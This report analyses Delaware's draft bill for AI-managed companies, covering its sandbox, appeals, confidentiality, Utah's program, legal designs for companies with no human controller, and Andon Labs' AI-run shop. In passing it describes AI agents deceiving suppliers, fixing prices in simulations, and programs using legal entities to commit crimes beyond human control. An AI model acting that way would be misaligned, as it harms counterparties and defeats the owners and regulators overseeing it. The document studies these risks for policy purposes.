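- that Delaware has authorized the test, and that the AIC and its owner have liability protections
- that the state does not endorse or recommend the innovation
- that the test is temporary, with its expected end date
- how to complain to the Sandbox Administrator or the attorney general
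- that the shop, by going ahead, accepts the Court of Chancery as the only forum for disputes

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez present these notices as real protection, because a customer would know that the company is temporary and autonomous and where to turn if something goes wrong. A careful customer might also want to know which rules the state had waived and how much capital Harbor Parts held. The company would not have to disclose either, though the committee could require it to.

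The last notice could cost a small customer the most. A shop in Ohio with a $900 complaint about brake pads could normally take it to a nearby small-claims court. But it would have to sue Harbor Parts in Delaware, in a court where companies generally need a lawyer, so it might write off the $900 instead.

A shop that never received the notice would have a better chance of suing in its home state, because its consent depends on that notice. The draft also gives the Court of Chancery "exclusive jurisdiction" over these disputes, but a state cannot normally stop another state's courts from hearing a case. In a 2014 case about the Kloiber family's trust, the Court of Chancery read similar words in another Delaware statute as dividing cases among Delaware's own courts.

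#### Individuals

Section 8007(b) lets an AIC test its business only with counterparties, which must be entities. An AIC therefore could not run a shop like Andon Market in San Francisco, because most of the shoppers would be individuals. Harbor Parts could not sell to a mechanic who had never formed a company.

This would spare consumers some risk, if the drafters intended it. Other parts of the draft suggest they may not have thought it through. For example, customers would learn how to report a "consumer protection matter", and the definition of an innovation includes one that benefits "the public at large". The draft also leaves unclear whether an AIC could hire staff. An employee is an individual, but paying wages may not count as testing an innovation.

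Individuals could still get hurt, as the drivers in the brake example did. An AIC that managed freight or stored business records could injure a pedestrian or leak an office worker's salary. If the innovation failed, Harbor Holdings would have to report what it had done to prevent harm to counterparties. The draft does not require such a report about anyone else, although the committee's rules on reporting adverse events could.

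### Supervision and suspension

Once Harbor Parts was running, the Administrator could demand its records at any time. Harbor Holdings would have to report adverse events and security breaches promptly, and file periodic reports if the committee set rules for them. The draft does not require officials to carry out any audits, so they could comply with it by waiting for problems to be reported.

The Administrator's power to stop a company is much stronger. Under § 8009(e), the Administrator could suspend or revoke Harbor Holdings' participation at once, and order Harbor Parts dissolved, needing only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a violation had occurred or was about to occur. The grounds include crimes, deceptive practices, breaches of either chapter, and business outside the statement of purpose or the approved application. They also cover anything against public policy or "harmful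 to the interests of this State or its residents". The committee could add more grounds.

Such broad grounds would let officials act on a danger that nobody had predicted, but also close a company for embarrassing the state. The grounds apply to what the "sandbox participant" does, which means the owner, Harbor Holdings, and not to what the AI agent does by itself. If the agent began deceiving suppliers without its owner's knowledge, Harbor Holdings could object that it had done nothing wrong. The catch-all ground might not help, since it too depends on the participant's conduct. The committee could fix this with a rule that attributes the agent's acts to the owner.

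#### Appeals

Harbor Holdings could appeal the Administrator's decision to the Sandbox Committee. The Secretary of State chairs that committee, so a secretary who had personally ordered the suspension would also preside over the appeal and vote on it. The draft does not require the secretary to step aside.

The committee's decisions would be final. Delaware's Administrative Procedures Act normally lets a company appeal an agency's ruling against it to the Superior Court. The draft would bar such appeals for admissions, suspensions and revocations, and it adds that the committee's decisions are not "otherwise appealable".

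The best argument for abolishing the appeal is that an AI agent could complete thousands of transactions while a court considered whether to pause a suspension order. But legislators could deal with that by keeping the company closed during an appeal.

Even when the law provides no appeal, the Superior Court can sometimes review an official decision for basic legal errors through a procedure called certiorari. Harbor Holdings could also argue that Delaware had taken its property without the fair hearing that the US Constitution requires. Its claim would be stronger than a rejected applicant's because it would already own a working business.

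The ban on appeals could hurt the public too. If the committee admitted a dangerous company, the company's competitors and neighbors could not use the Administrative Procedures Act to ask a judge to overturn the decision. Injured people could still sue the AIC for damages.

### How the deadlines fit together

The draft's three time limits start on different days. The 24-month limit on a test starts on the day the company receives its registration number, and the act's 36-month limit starts at enactment. The sandbox's 30-month limit starts when the Administrator publishes a notice or six months after enactment, whichever comes first.

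Suppose the bill became law on July 1, 2027.

| Event | Sandbox opens at once | Sandbox opens after six months |
|---|---|---|
| First applications | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Last registration that allows a 24-month test | January 1, 2028 | July 1, 2028 |
| Sandbox closes | January 1, 2030 | July 1, 2030 |
| Act expires | July 1, 2030 | July 1, 2030 |
| Final report due, if a test runs until the sandbox closes | July 1, 2030 | January 1, 2031 |

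If the sandbox opened at once, it would end six months before the act, but officials would have no time beforehand to appoint the committee or write its rules. A six-month delay would give them that time, and the sandbox and the act would end together.

Companies that joined late would have short tests. Under the slower schedule, a company that registered on January 1, 2030 would have six months, which might not cover a full year's accounts or the renewal of an annual contract. The committee could set an early deadline for applications, but that would turn away companies that wanted to learn from the first tests.

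#### Companies that outlive their tests

The end of a test would not automatically dissolve the AIC. Harbor Holdings would have to give 30 days' notice and then wind down the test within 60 days of its end. If it had not given notice, it would have to stop at once. Harbor Parts could remain a legal entity because Chapter 81 gives an AIC "perpetual duration" unless another law limits it.

The draft does not settle who would own Harbor Parts' warehouse after the act that created the company expired, or who would answer for a one-year warranty the company had sold the month before. A cautious owner would transfer the business to an ordinary LLC before then, or try to convert the AIC under the LLC Act. Harbor Holdings would also have to perform any continuing duties or find someone else to do so.

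Pending claims would face a similar problem. A Delaware statute preserves liabilities that arose under a law the legislature has since repealed, and a court might apply it to a law that expired. The injured drivers would then use that statute to enforce Harbor Holdings' duty to add money, and Harbor Holdings would argue that its liability shield had survived as well. The bill could prevent this dispute with a sentence applying Chapter 81 to everything that happened before the expiry date.

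#### The final report

The dates make it doubtful that the program's end would leave legislators "a full record for deciding how to legislate", as Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write. The committee would have six months after the last test to publish its final report. In the slower schedule, the report could come due six months after the act and the committee had ceased to exist. In the faster one, it could come due on the day of expiry, the day after Delaware's regular legislative session ends on June 30.

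Legislators might therefore have to decide whether to extend the act without the report. The committee could publish interim reports, but the draft does not require any. An earlier deadline for the last test or a later expiry date would give legislators the report in time.

### Utah's sandbox

Utah has run an AI sandbox since 2024. It offers companies relief from particular rules but does not create a new legal entity. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the sandbox's first agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions.

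The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency that regulates an industry must agree to any relief under the program. Delaware's draft has the same requirement, but most of its other terms differ.

| | Delaware's draft | Utah's program |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a test | Up to 24 months | Up to 12 months, with as many as two 12-month extensions |
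| Outside evaluation before approval | Not required | Required for new clinical proposals |
| Audits | At officials' discretion | Required during the agreement |
| Insurance | Optional, unless the committee requires it | Required in the clinical pilots, though a company may insure itself |
| New liability protection | For the AIC's owner | None |
| Power to end a test | On listed grounds | At any time, for any reason |

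Utah also publishes its agreements, while Delaware would keep applicants' filings confidential. Utah's participants have no property right in taking part, so a suspended company would have a weaker constitutional argument there than in Delaware.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) signed its best-known agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions that a physician has already written. Doctronic is an LLC, so its owners already have limited liability, and the agreement does not extend it. In the first phase, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the system can send renewals directly to the pharmacist.

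#### Results so far

About three months after the launch in January 2026, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. An outside team that attacked the system had found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits because it had left most of the work of measuring them for later phases.

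Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with it 91% of the time. The sample was small, and Doctronic supplies the state's data in monthly reports, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy checks the key figures. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as with each other, and that it usually erred on the side of caution. The 91% figure alone does not establish how safe the system is, because an unnecessary referral to a doctor does less harm than a dangerous refill.

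Utah set a stricter standard for its second prescribing company, Legion Health. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the company's first 250 decisions before it can move to lighter review, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

In April, 11 of the medical board's 14 members urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined, saying a physician was still reviewing every refill. The state did tighten the terms by removing two drugs from Doctronic's list and requiring 250 completed prescriptions in each group of medications, instead of 250 in total, before that group could advance.

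In October, Utah added pilots for acne care and postpartum physical therapy, with outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). On November 24, the state published draft legislation on clinical AI for the 2027 session. The draft would hold the company responsible as a health care provider and would not shield it from malpractice claims (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026). Delaware also hopes to move from a trial to permanent law, but with the owner's liability shield.

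Utah's results reveal little about whether an AI agent can run a company, because renewing a prescription is one narrow task and humans still manage Doctronic. But Utah's method of starting with full human review could be useful. For instance, Delaware's committee might want Harbor Holdings' staff to approve the agent's first 250 orders.

Software that needed approval for every order might fall outside the draft's definition of an AI agent, which would prevent it from managing an AIC. The committee could avoid this conflict by having Harbor Holdings test the agent under full review before forming Harbor Parts, and having people check a sample of the agent's decisions afterward.

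## Which records would be secret

Delaware developed much of the AIC plan at public meetings, but it does not appear to have disclosed who helped the Secretary of State design the program or what the state and Norm Ai have agreed to. If the draft bill became law, anyone could look up an AIC's owner and line of business but could see almost nothing that the company told regulators. Both gaps support Comer's complaint about a lack of transparency, although he mainly requested documents about how the state made the plan.

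### How openly Delaware made the plan

Delaware's Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires public bodies like the Delaware AI Commission and its subcommittees to announce their meetings, admit the public and keep minutes. The Commission's page on the state website, *About Delaware’s AI Commission*, listed the sandbox subcommittee's October 1, 2025 session among upcoming public meetings. Reporters covered Commission meetings on the plan in July 2025 and June 2026.

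The Delaware AI Commission's annual report listed its 2026 meetings as January 23, April 24, July 24 and October 23, so anyone relying on it could easily have missed the June meeting. The state may have announced the June date separately.

The state also published the names of the sandbox subcommittee's 15 members on the Delaware AI Commission's *Subcommittees* page. They include Travis Laster, a judge on the Court of Chancery, and Owen Lefkon of the attorney general's office. The page does not mention Norm Ai, but it lists no employer for six of the members.

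No similar list appears to exist for Patibanda-Sanchez's separate study group. The Commission's annual report mentions the group but not its members, meetings or papers. FOIA can apply to a committee that an official asks for advice, so the group may have had to meet in public too. The state could argue that the group was only an informal gathering of staff and advisers.

Spotlight Delaware posted the full draft in June, and Quinn still linked to that copy in November. It is unclear whether the state also posted it. Outsiders could use the full text to check officials' descriptions of the draft, including Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's account of the liability shield.

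#### Norm Ai and the missing safety assessment

WHYY, a public radio station, asked the Delaware Department of State whether it was paying Norm Ai and what written agreements they had. The department declined to answer, WHYY reported in *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, almost four weeks before Comer's letter. When Meyer signed the sandbox resolution in 2025, he promised to prioritize "transparency, public trust, and thoughtful oversight", according to Delaware News.

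FOIA gives people access to records but doesn't require officials to answer questions, so an official who declines a reporter's questions hasn't refused a FOIA request. A contract between a state agency and a company is generally a public record, except for any trade secrets in it, so a Delaware resident could request one now. The request could also cover Norm Ai's emails to the Secretary of State's office, but not its emails to legislators, which FOIA exempts.

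Even if the draft became law, its new exemption would cover the records of companies that applied to the sandbox or joined it, not the state's own papers about how it developed the plan. Delaware therefore could not use the exemption to withhold the safety assessments that Comer requested.

No such assessment appears to be public, and the Commission's 2025 report does not mention one. The draft would make each applicant describe its own risks, but it would not require the state to study the risks of AI-run companies in general. Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that there was "no overarching regulatory plan" for dealing with the harm they could cause.

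Officials may see the sandbox itself as the assessment. Patibanda-Sanchez said in June that the state wanted to test AICs "instead of just trying it out for the first time", Spotlight Delaware reported. But a test with real customers can injure people. A study beforehand could, for instance, help legislators decide which industries to exclude.

### What the exemption would cover

Section 8011(a) of the draft for the Delaware General Assembly would exempt from FOIA any record "of" an applicant or participant that the Sandbox Administrator or Sandbox Committee receives while running the program. These records include applications, accident reports and regular updates on the test. The draft's definition of a record also includes everything an AI agent takes in or produces. If officials copied 10,000 emails and orders from the AI agent at Harbor Parts, the hypothetical truck-parts wholesaler,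 the public could not use FOIA to see any of them.

The exemption probably would not cover records that officials write themselves. The order admitting Harbor Parts' owner, Harbor Holdings, would have to list the rules the state had waived. A resident could probably obtain that order, although the draft does not require the committee to publish it. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a customer's complaint, which is about the company but comes from someone else. Another part of § 8011 suggests that the drafters expected complaints to stay confidential.

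FOIA's rules on meetings would still apply to the committee. It would generally have to vote in public but could close a meeting to discuss exempt records. The committee could therefore discuss the danger from Harbor Parts' brakes in private and then admit the company in a public vote.

#### The duty of confidentiality

Section 8002(h) requires committee members to keep confidential any record the committee receives under the sandbox chapter. This duty is broader than the FOIA exemption because it would also cover a letter from a rival company or a trade association.

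The duty of confidentiality would apply to the four legislators who attend without a vote. They might read that an AIC had caused a serious accident but could not show the report to colleagues deciding whether to extend the program. The draft sets no penalty for breaking this duty. It also protects the committee, the Administrator and the agencies they consult from liability for disclosing a company's records, so Harbor Holdings could not recover damages from them for a leak.

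One clause appears to bar the companies from disclosing some records. If the state shares a complaint or the results of an investigation with another agency, the "sandbox participant may not disclose the information to the general public" unless a law requires it. Read literally, the clause would stop Harbor Holdings from publishing a report that cleared it of wrongdoing. The drafters may have meant to restrict officials instead.

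### Who could see a company's filings

Section 8011(b) lists the bodies with which officials may share a company's records. It does not oblige them to share anything.

| Who | Access to the company's filings with regulators | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| The public | None through FOIA | Certificate of formation and program reports |
| Counterparties | None through FOIA | Also the required notices before a transaction |
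| An injured third party | None through FOIA | Could seek records from the company in a lawsuit |
| Delaware agencies | If officials choose to share them | Could use their own investigative powers |
| Federal agencies | If officials choose to share them | Could use their own investigative powers |
| Grand juries | In response to a lawful subpoena | Could also subpoena the company |
| Congress | Not on the list | Public records, or records that a federal agency holds |

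The list includes foreign regulators with authority over the company, but not regulators in other US states. If Harbor Parts' brakes failed in Ohio, Delaware could more easily share the accident report with a Canadian regulator that oversaw the company than with an Ohio regulator. The Sandbox Committee is allowed to make agreements with other states' regulators, which could perhaps fill this gap. Section 8011 also allows disclosure in connection with a law enforcement agency's court case.

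An injured driver could sue Harbor Parts and demand its records through discovery, the process in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence. The text of Section 8011 does not stop anyone from using the records in court, though its title includes the phrase "evidentiary effect". But the driver would have to sue before learning what the company had told the state, and without that information, a lawyer might not think the case was worth taking.

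The draft also gives officials no clear power to warn the public. If Harbor Holdings reported that its brake parts were failing, the Administrator could tell the federal vehicle safety agency but would not have to. The committee could perhaps mention the problem in an interim report. A clause allowing disclosure to prevent serious harm would let officials act faster.

#### Congress

A congressional committee does not normally count as a federal agency. The federal Administrative Procedure Act, for example, excludes Congress from its definition of an agency. If the House Oversight Committee asked for Harbor Parts' accident reports, Delaware officials would have no clear authority to hand them over, and members of the Sandbox Committee would have a duty to keep them confidential.

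Delaware could therefore cite the act when refusing a voluntary request. The act would be weaker grounds for refusing a valid congressional subpoena, because federal law generally overrides conflicting state law. Congress could also request the reports from a federal agency that had already received them. Delaware's legislature is also missing from the list, even though it would decide whether to make the AIC permanent. Legislators could add legislative committees to the list and require them to protect trade secrets.

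### What anyone could look up

An AIC's certificate of formation would be a public record under § 81-117. It would name the member and include the statement of purpose. Ordinary LLCs, which make up most of Delaware's register, do not have to disclose their owners or line of business in their certificates.

That openness would extend only to a company's immediate owners, because every member in the sandbox would itself be an entity. A driver could learn that Harbor Holdings LLC owned Harbor Parts, but the register might not show who owned Harbor Holdings.

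The certificate would not identify the AI agent, and the AIC would not have to file the operating agreement that describes the agent. Chapter 81 gives only current and former members a right to see the AIC's records. If three AICs used the same faulty model, a reporter could not learn this from their certificates.

Lawsuits might reveal more, because filings in the Court of Chancery are generally public, although a judge can allow a company to keep sensitive parts confidential. Delaware's data-breach law would still apply, so an AIC's owner might have to notify people whose personal information had leaked.

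#### The program's reports

The committee could publish interim reports on the number of applicants, the general types of business in the sandbox and the results, but § 8013 does not require them. It does require a final report with "findings and recommendations". The draft does not specify what else the report must contain, so the committee could leave out the number of accidents or complaints.

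The report could include companies' information only if it was not otherwise confidential. The committee might conclude that it could report accidents at two of nine companies without naming the companies. That would help legislators judge the program, but a repair shop deciding whether to buy from Harbor Parts could not tell from the report whether it was one of the two. Legislators could require annual figures for applications, waivers, accidents and complaints, along with a list of participants.

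### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. An application would include the company's test plan, financial information and data-security measures. A competitor could copy the plan, and a thief could use the security details to trick the AI agent. Companies might stay out of the sandbox if joining it exposed their best ideas.

Secrecy can also encourage companies to report problems honestly. Harbor Holdings would probably be the first to know that its AI agent had ordered untested brake parts. If its managers expected their report to appear in the news the next day, they might delay it, describe the problem vaguely or decide that it did not count as an adverse event. Officials might then learn about a dangerous fault too late to stop it.

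FOIA already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so § 8011 would mainly hide records that do not qualify for that protection, such as an applicant's past convictions or a plain description of an accident. Quinn notes that the exemption raises questions about accountability as well as transparency. Those questions matter more for an AIC than for many companies because its liability shield could leave strangers it harms to bear part of their own losses.

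Honest reporting does not require this much secrecy either. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots since 1976 and removes identifying details before publishing them. Delaware could do the same with AICs' accident reports, though with only a few participants, readers might guess which company was involved. The draft would also require companies to report adverse events, so the state would not depend entirely on voluntary reports.

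A narrower exemption could protect business plans and security details while letting the public see accident summaries, waivers and the results of completed investigations. Utah publishes its sandbox agreements, and companies have joined its program anyway.

Delaware legislators may consider the AIC exemption alongside wider changes to FOIA. A leading Democrat in the state Senate wants to broadly reform the 50-year-old law (Baker, 2026, *Top Delaware Senate Democrat calls for reforms to state's transparency law*). The proposed changes cover both access to records and the procedures for requesting them (Bouthier, 2026, *Bill opens door to possible FOIA revisions in Delaware*). It is unclear whether they would affect exemptions in other laws. If not, legislators could make public records easier to obtain in general while still exempting most of what AICs tell the state.

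## Whether software can already run a company

Delaware law does not let software hold the title of director or manager, but an ordinary company can already leave most of its decisions to an AI agent. Some of the harm that worries Comer could therefore happen without the draft bill. The AIC would go further by making the agent the official manager and changing what its owner risks.

### What Delaware allows now

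The rule for corporations is stricter. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a human being (a "natural person"). Directors could ask an AI agent for advice on every decision, but shareholders could sue them for neglecting their duties if they approved whatever it proposed.

There may be ways around this rule. Section 141(a) lets a corporation's certificate give the board's work to someone else. In *Algorithmic Entities*, law professor LoPucki (2018) describes testing this by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate states that it has no board and that an LLC manages it. Delaware accepted the filing, and LoPucki concluded that no human has to help manage a Delaware corporation. A court might disagree, since accepting a filing is not a ruling that the structure is valid. A program that controlled a corporation's shares could also hire directors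 who follow its instructions. LoPucki cites two people who each held more than 4,000 directorships.

The rules for LLCs are looser, since the members and any managers can divide power among themselves almost as they like. But the LLC Act defines a manager as a "person", and its definition of a person covers humans, companies, trusts, governments and any other "individual or entity". Software is none of these, because the law treats it as property.

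An LLC can still let software run the business without giving it a title. Harbor Holdings, the hypothetical owner of the truck-parts wholesaler, could form Harbor Parts as an ordinary LLC, name itself manager and let the same AI agent do the same work through the company's bank account. Delaware's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognizes contracts that programs make with each other, even if no human reviewed the terms.

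The law would treat the agent in that LLC as a tool. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that only a person can be an agent in the legal sense. Harbor Holdings would remain the manager and could be liable for its own carelessness in that role. The draft bill would remove the obstacle to an AI manager by counting the AI agent as a person when it acts in that role.

Accounts of Nay's 2023 *Science* article differ on how much the law already permits. The newsletter The Innovation Attorney says the article argues that no state's company statutes bar an AI system from making a company's decisions, while The Next Web attributes to it a narrower claim about several states. The broader claim is hard to reconcile with Delaware's rule on corporate directors. The newsletter is more convincing when it notes that the bill would settle the question by statute, so a court would not have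 to decide it for the first time in a live dispute.

### Bayern's company without members

Harbor Holdings could overrule its software or switch it off. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that LLC statutes also allow a company with no such owner. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
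2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to doing whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and its equipment to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The program would have no rights of its own, but it would control a company that could own a house, sign contracts and hire a lawyer. The program would not need to be very intelligent. Bayern's examples include a simple service that brokers online storage.

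The main objection is to the last step. The lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that courts would not let an LLC continue without members. New York's statute, for instance, defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons". Scherer also thinks judges would reject the result as absurd.

Bayern replies that a definition does not override a statute's working rules. Virginia's law and the national model statute both let an LLC form before it has any members. The model statute dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads it as letting the operating agreement change that limit. These provisions show that legislators have accepted companies without members for some purposes. They are weaker evidence that legislators would accept a company that never has members, since an LLC formed without members is normally expected to get an owner.

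Delaware's statute is less favorable to Bayern's argument than the model statute. It defines an LLC as having at least one member and dissolves a company that has none, unless a new member joins within 90 days or another period set in the operating agreement. A founder could set that period at 100 years, but a judge might refuse to enforce it. Even if one did refuse, winding up the company could take years.

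#### Companies that own each other

Bayern's second design avoids the problem. The founder forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company still has a member, but no human controls either. LoPucki doubts that the memberless version works but thinks the two-company version would probably be possible in nearly every state.

A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members chosen mostly at random, whose operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. If the founder paid 20 of them to always vote no, at most 980 could vote yes, and the program's instructions would stand.

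By the time anyone objected, a judge might find it hard to undo what the company had done. In one of Bayern's examples, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbors find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. If they sued, they would have to show that the company had wronged them, and the judge would have to decide who should get the house. Delaware's attorney general would have a clearer legal basis to act, since the LLC Act lets the state ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC that abuses its powers. No court appears to have ruled on either of Bayern's designs.

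The AIC draft would block the simplest versions. An AIC without a member would dissolve, and one AIC could not be the member of another. But the draft does not forbid an AIC from owning the LLC that owns it, so if the owners of Harbor Holdings transferred it to Harbor Parts AIC, the two companies would own each other. Officials could probably shut down such a company during the sandbox, but the gap would matter if the AIC became permanent. Legislators could close the gap by requiring a human to control every member, directly or through other companies.

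### LoPucki's warning about crime

LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a company in which a program alone makes the decisions and the program's human creator can no longer modify it. According to LoPucki, these companies would have their greatest advantage in crime, because the police cannot imprison a program and it has no friends or relatives to restrain it.

A company gives the program an identity it can use to do business. Without a company, a program could still encrypt a hospital's files and collect a ransom in cryptocurrency, but it would struggle to open a bank account or rent an office. A program posing as a human could also be exposed if anyone asked to meet in person. But a company is a familiar business partner and can send a different employee to each meeting.

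Programs are also easy to copy. LoPucki imagines ten countries that each have a 90% chance of banning such companies. A program with a company in every country would keep one of them on average. If the countries decided independently, the chance that at least one survived would be about 65%.

Some people might create these companies for terrorism, out of curiosity, or to escape blame. A founder could tell a program to make as much money as possible, give up control, and later deny intending the crimes it committed.

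#### Why states might not stop it

LoPucki expects little help from the states, because they compete for company fees. If Delaware banned software from controlling companies, the internal affairs doctrine would let founders avoid the ban by forming their companies elsewhere, and Delaware would lose the fees. Bayern (2019) agrees that a company allowed in one place could probably operate in others, but is less alarmed and would rather deal with abuses as they appear.

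The warning is most convincing on anonymity. LoPucki cites a study in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to formation firms around the world, and 22% of the firms they approached required no identity documents. LoPucki doubted that Congress would make companies report their real owners. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the United States.

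The prediction about crime remains speculative. There appears to be no known case of software controlling a criminal company without any human. Such software would also depend on computing services and payment accounts, which providers could shut off if they discovered what it was doing.

#### How this differs from Comer's objection

Comer is worried about people who could profit from an AIC while others bear the losses from its mistakes. LoPucki worries most about companies that no person controls. An AIC would not normally meet LoPucki's definition of such a company, because its owner would keep control over the AI agent. The two concerns overlap when someone uses software to distance themselves from wrongdoing.

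Comer's worry about competition is that companies will use regulation against their rivals, while LoPucki's is that states will attract companies by regulating them less. By LoPucki's reasoning, another state might copy the AIC but leave out the capital rules.

Like LoPucki, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez doubt that a ban would work. But they see legal identity as the remedy, while LoPucki thinks it is what makes autonomous systems so dangerous. The AIC's named owner and public notices would address part of LoPucki's concern, but a criminal could still form an anonymous LLC even if the bill passed.

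#### Recent proposals

Much recent scholarship is about what rights and duties AI agents should have, and whether a human should stay responsible for them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them the rights of legal persons. Delaware's draft would do something similar on a small scale by requiring the AI agent to obey the operating agreement but not allowing it to own property.

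*How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) proposes using the A-corp to tie each AI's actions to a human owner, but an AIC's immediate owner could be another company.

Brensing (2026) emphasizes structured cooperation between humans and AI systems more than control. A pilot using limited companies in the European Union is in development. Bayern has also returned to the subject in "Autonomous Organizations and the Decline of Anthropocentric Law", an article in the journal *Laws* (FSU College of Law, *Professor Shawn Bayern*, 2026).

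### Companies that run on blockchain software

Quinn notes that several states already recognize businesses that use blockchain software to govern themselves. A blockchain is a shared database that no single party controls. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that makes decisions through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain. Its members usually vote with digital tokens. If they vote to pay a designer $5,000, a smart contract can send the money automatically. Most smart contracts follow fixed rules, while an AI agent can choose actions that nobody listed in advance.

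Members of a DAO that never registers as a company can be made to pay its debts themselves. After thieves stole about $55 million from users of a trading system called bZx, some of the victims sued the DAO behind it. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal court in California let the victims proceed on the theory that the token holders were partners and so could be personally liable for the DAO's debts. In 2024, another federal judge in California reached a similar conclusion about Lido DAO and some of its large investors.

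In 2021, Wyoming let DAOs register as a type of LLC, which gives their members limited liability. The original law allowed an "algorithmically managed" company if people could update its smart contracts. Since amendments in 2022, the members manage the company, either alone or together with its smart contracts. Members owe each other no fiduciary duties unless the company's documents impose them.

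Tennessee followed in 2022 with a law that lets a DAO choose to be managed by its members or by smart contract. Vermont has let LLCs govern themselves wholly or partly through blockchain technology since 2018. In both states, members have the usual LLC protection from the company's debts.

Some companies have registered under these forms, but it is unclear how many do real business. A software collective called dOrg registered in Vermont in 2019. American CryptoFed became Wyoming's first DAO LLC in July 2021, and by November the US Securities and Exchange Commission had moved to block the registration of its tokens. Wyoming's recognition of the company had not settled whether it complied with federal law.

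Wyoming added a nonprofit form in 2024 for groups of at least 100 members. Token holders of Uniswap, a large cryptocurrency exchange, voted to adopt it in 2025. Wyoming therefore needed a second law to attract some of the best-known DAOs, and the first version of Delaware's AIC may likewise bring in few companies and little revenue.

### An ordinary LLC, a DAO LLC and an AIC

| | Delaware LLC | Wyoming DAO LLC | Proposed AIC |
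|---|---|---|---|
| Who may manage | The members, or a human or entity they name | The members, alone or with smart contracts | An AI agent |
| Owner | At least one human or entity | At least one human or entity | Exactly one member, which must be a Delaware entity in the sandbox |
| Minimum capital | None | None | An amount that the Secretary of State sets |
| Duty to add money | Only what the members promise | Only what the members promise | Whenever the AIC is not adequately capitalized |
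| Supervision | No special program | No special program | State approval, reports and possible audits |
| Public sign that software is involved | None required | "DAO" or a similar label in the name | The name, the certificate and notices to counterparties |

A business that only wanted an AI agent to do the work could choose the LLC and avoid the AIC's capital rules, supervision and time limit. The AIC would appeal more to an owner who wanted a waiver, clearer authority for the AI agent or extra protection from claims that the company was the owner's agent. The bill would add a risk by providing that protection, but a careless AI agent could order the same untested brake parts for either kind of company.

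Legislators could also extend some of the AIC's safeguards to ordinary LLCs, for example by requiring a company to tell its customers when software makes most of its decisions. The draft does not apply those safeguards to ordinary LLCs, so Harbor Holdings could avoid the notices required of an AIC by keeping the title of manager.

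## What trials of AI-run businesses have shown

Much of the evidence on how AI agents run a business comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts them in charge of small shops and records what happens. The agents have become better at routine buying and selling, but they still lose track of their own rules and records. In simulations, some have also fixed prices. Andon Labs has a commercial interest in the results. In September 2026 it announced Pion, an agent designed to run any company, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

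### Andon Market

Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by the AI agent Luna, opened on April 10, 2026. Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. Luna uses Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

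Luna found the painters and interviewed job applicants. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. People still have to unlock the door, fill the shelves and watch for shoplifters.

Accounts differ on how much Luna manages by itself. In *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post written 13 days after the shop opened, Luna said it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and referred problems such as a broken checkout tool to a human "Board". Luna's description of its own independence is weak evidence. One of the shop's clerks told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI held a checklist. He also called Luna a decent manager.

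The shop has done badly as a business. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. It also muddled the staff schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. The shop had lost $13,000 within about two weeks of opening. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

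SFGate, as quoted by Slashdot, reported that by September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and sales were far below the cost of running the AI. The full loss may be larger, because five months' rent alone would come to $37,500 and it is unclear whether the balance reflects all the rent and wages.

Delaware's sandbox would exclude a shop like this, but a wholesaler could lose money in the same way. If the minimum capital were $75,000, the owner of an AIC with $60,000 left would have to add at least $15,000. The added money would help protect suppliers, but it would not stop the agent from ordering more candles. Officials might not learn of the shortfall until they received a periodic report or asked for the accounts.

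#### A forgotten policy

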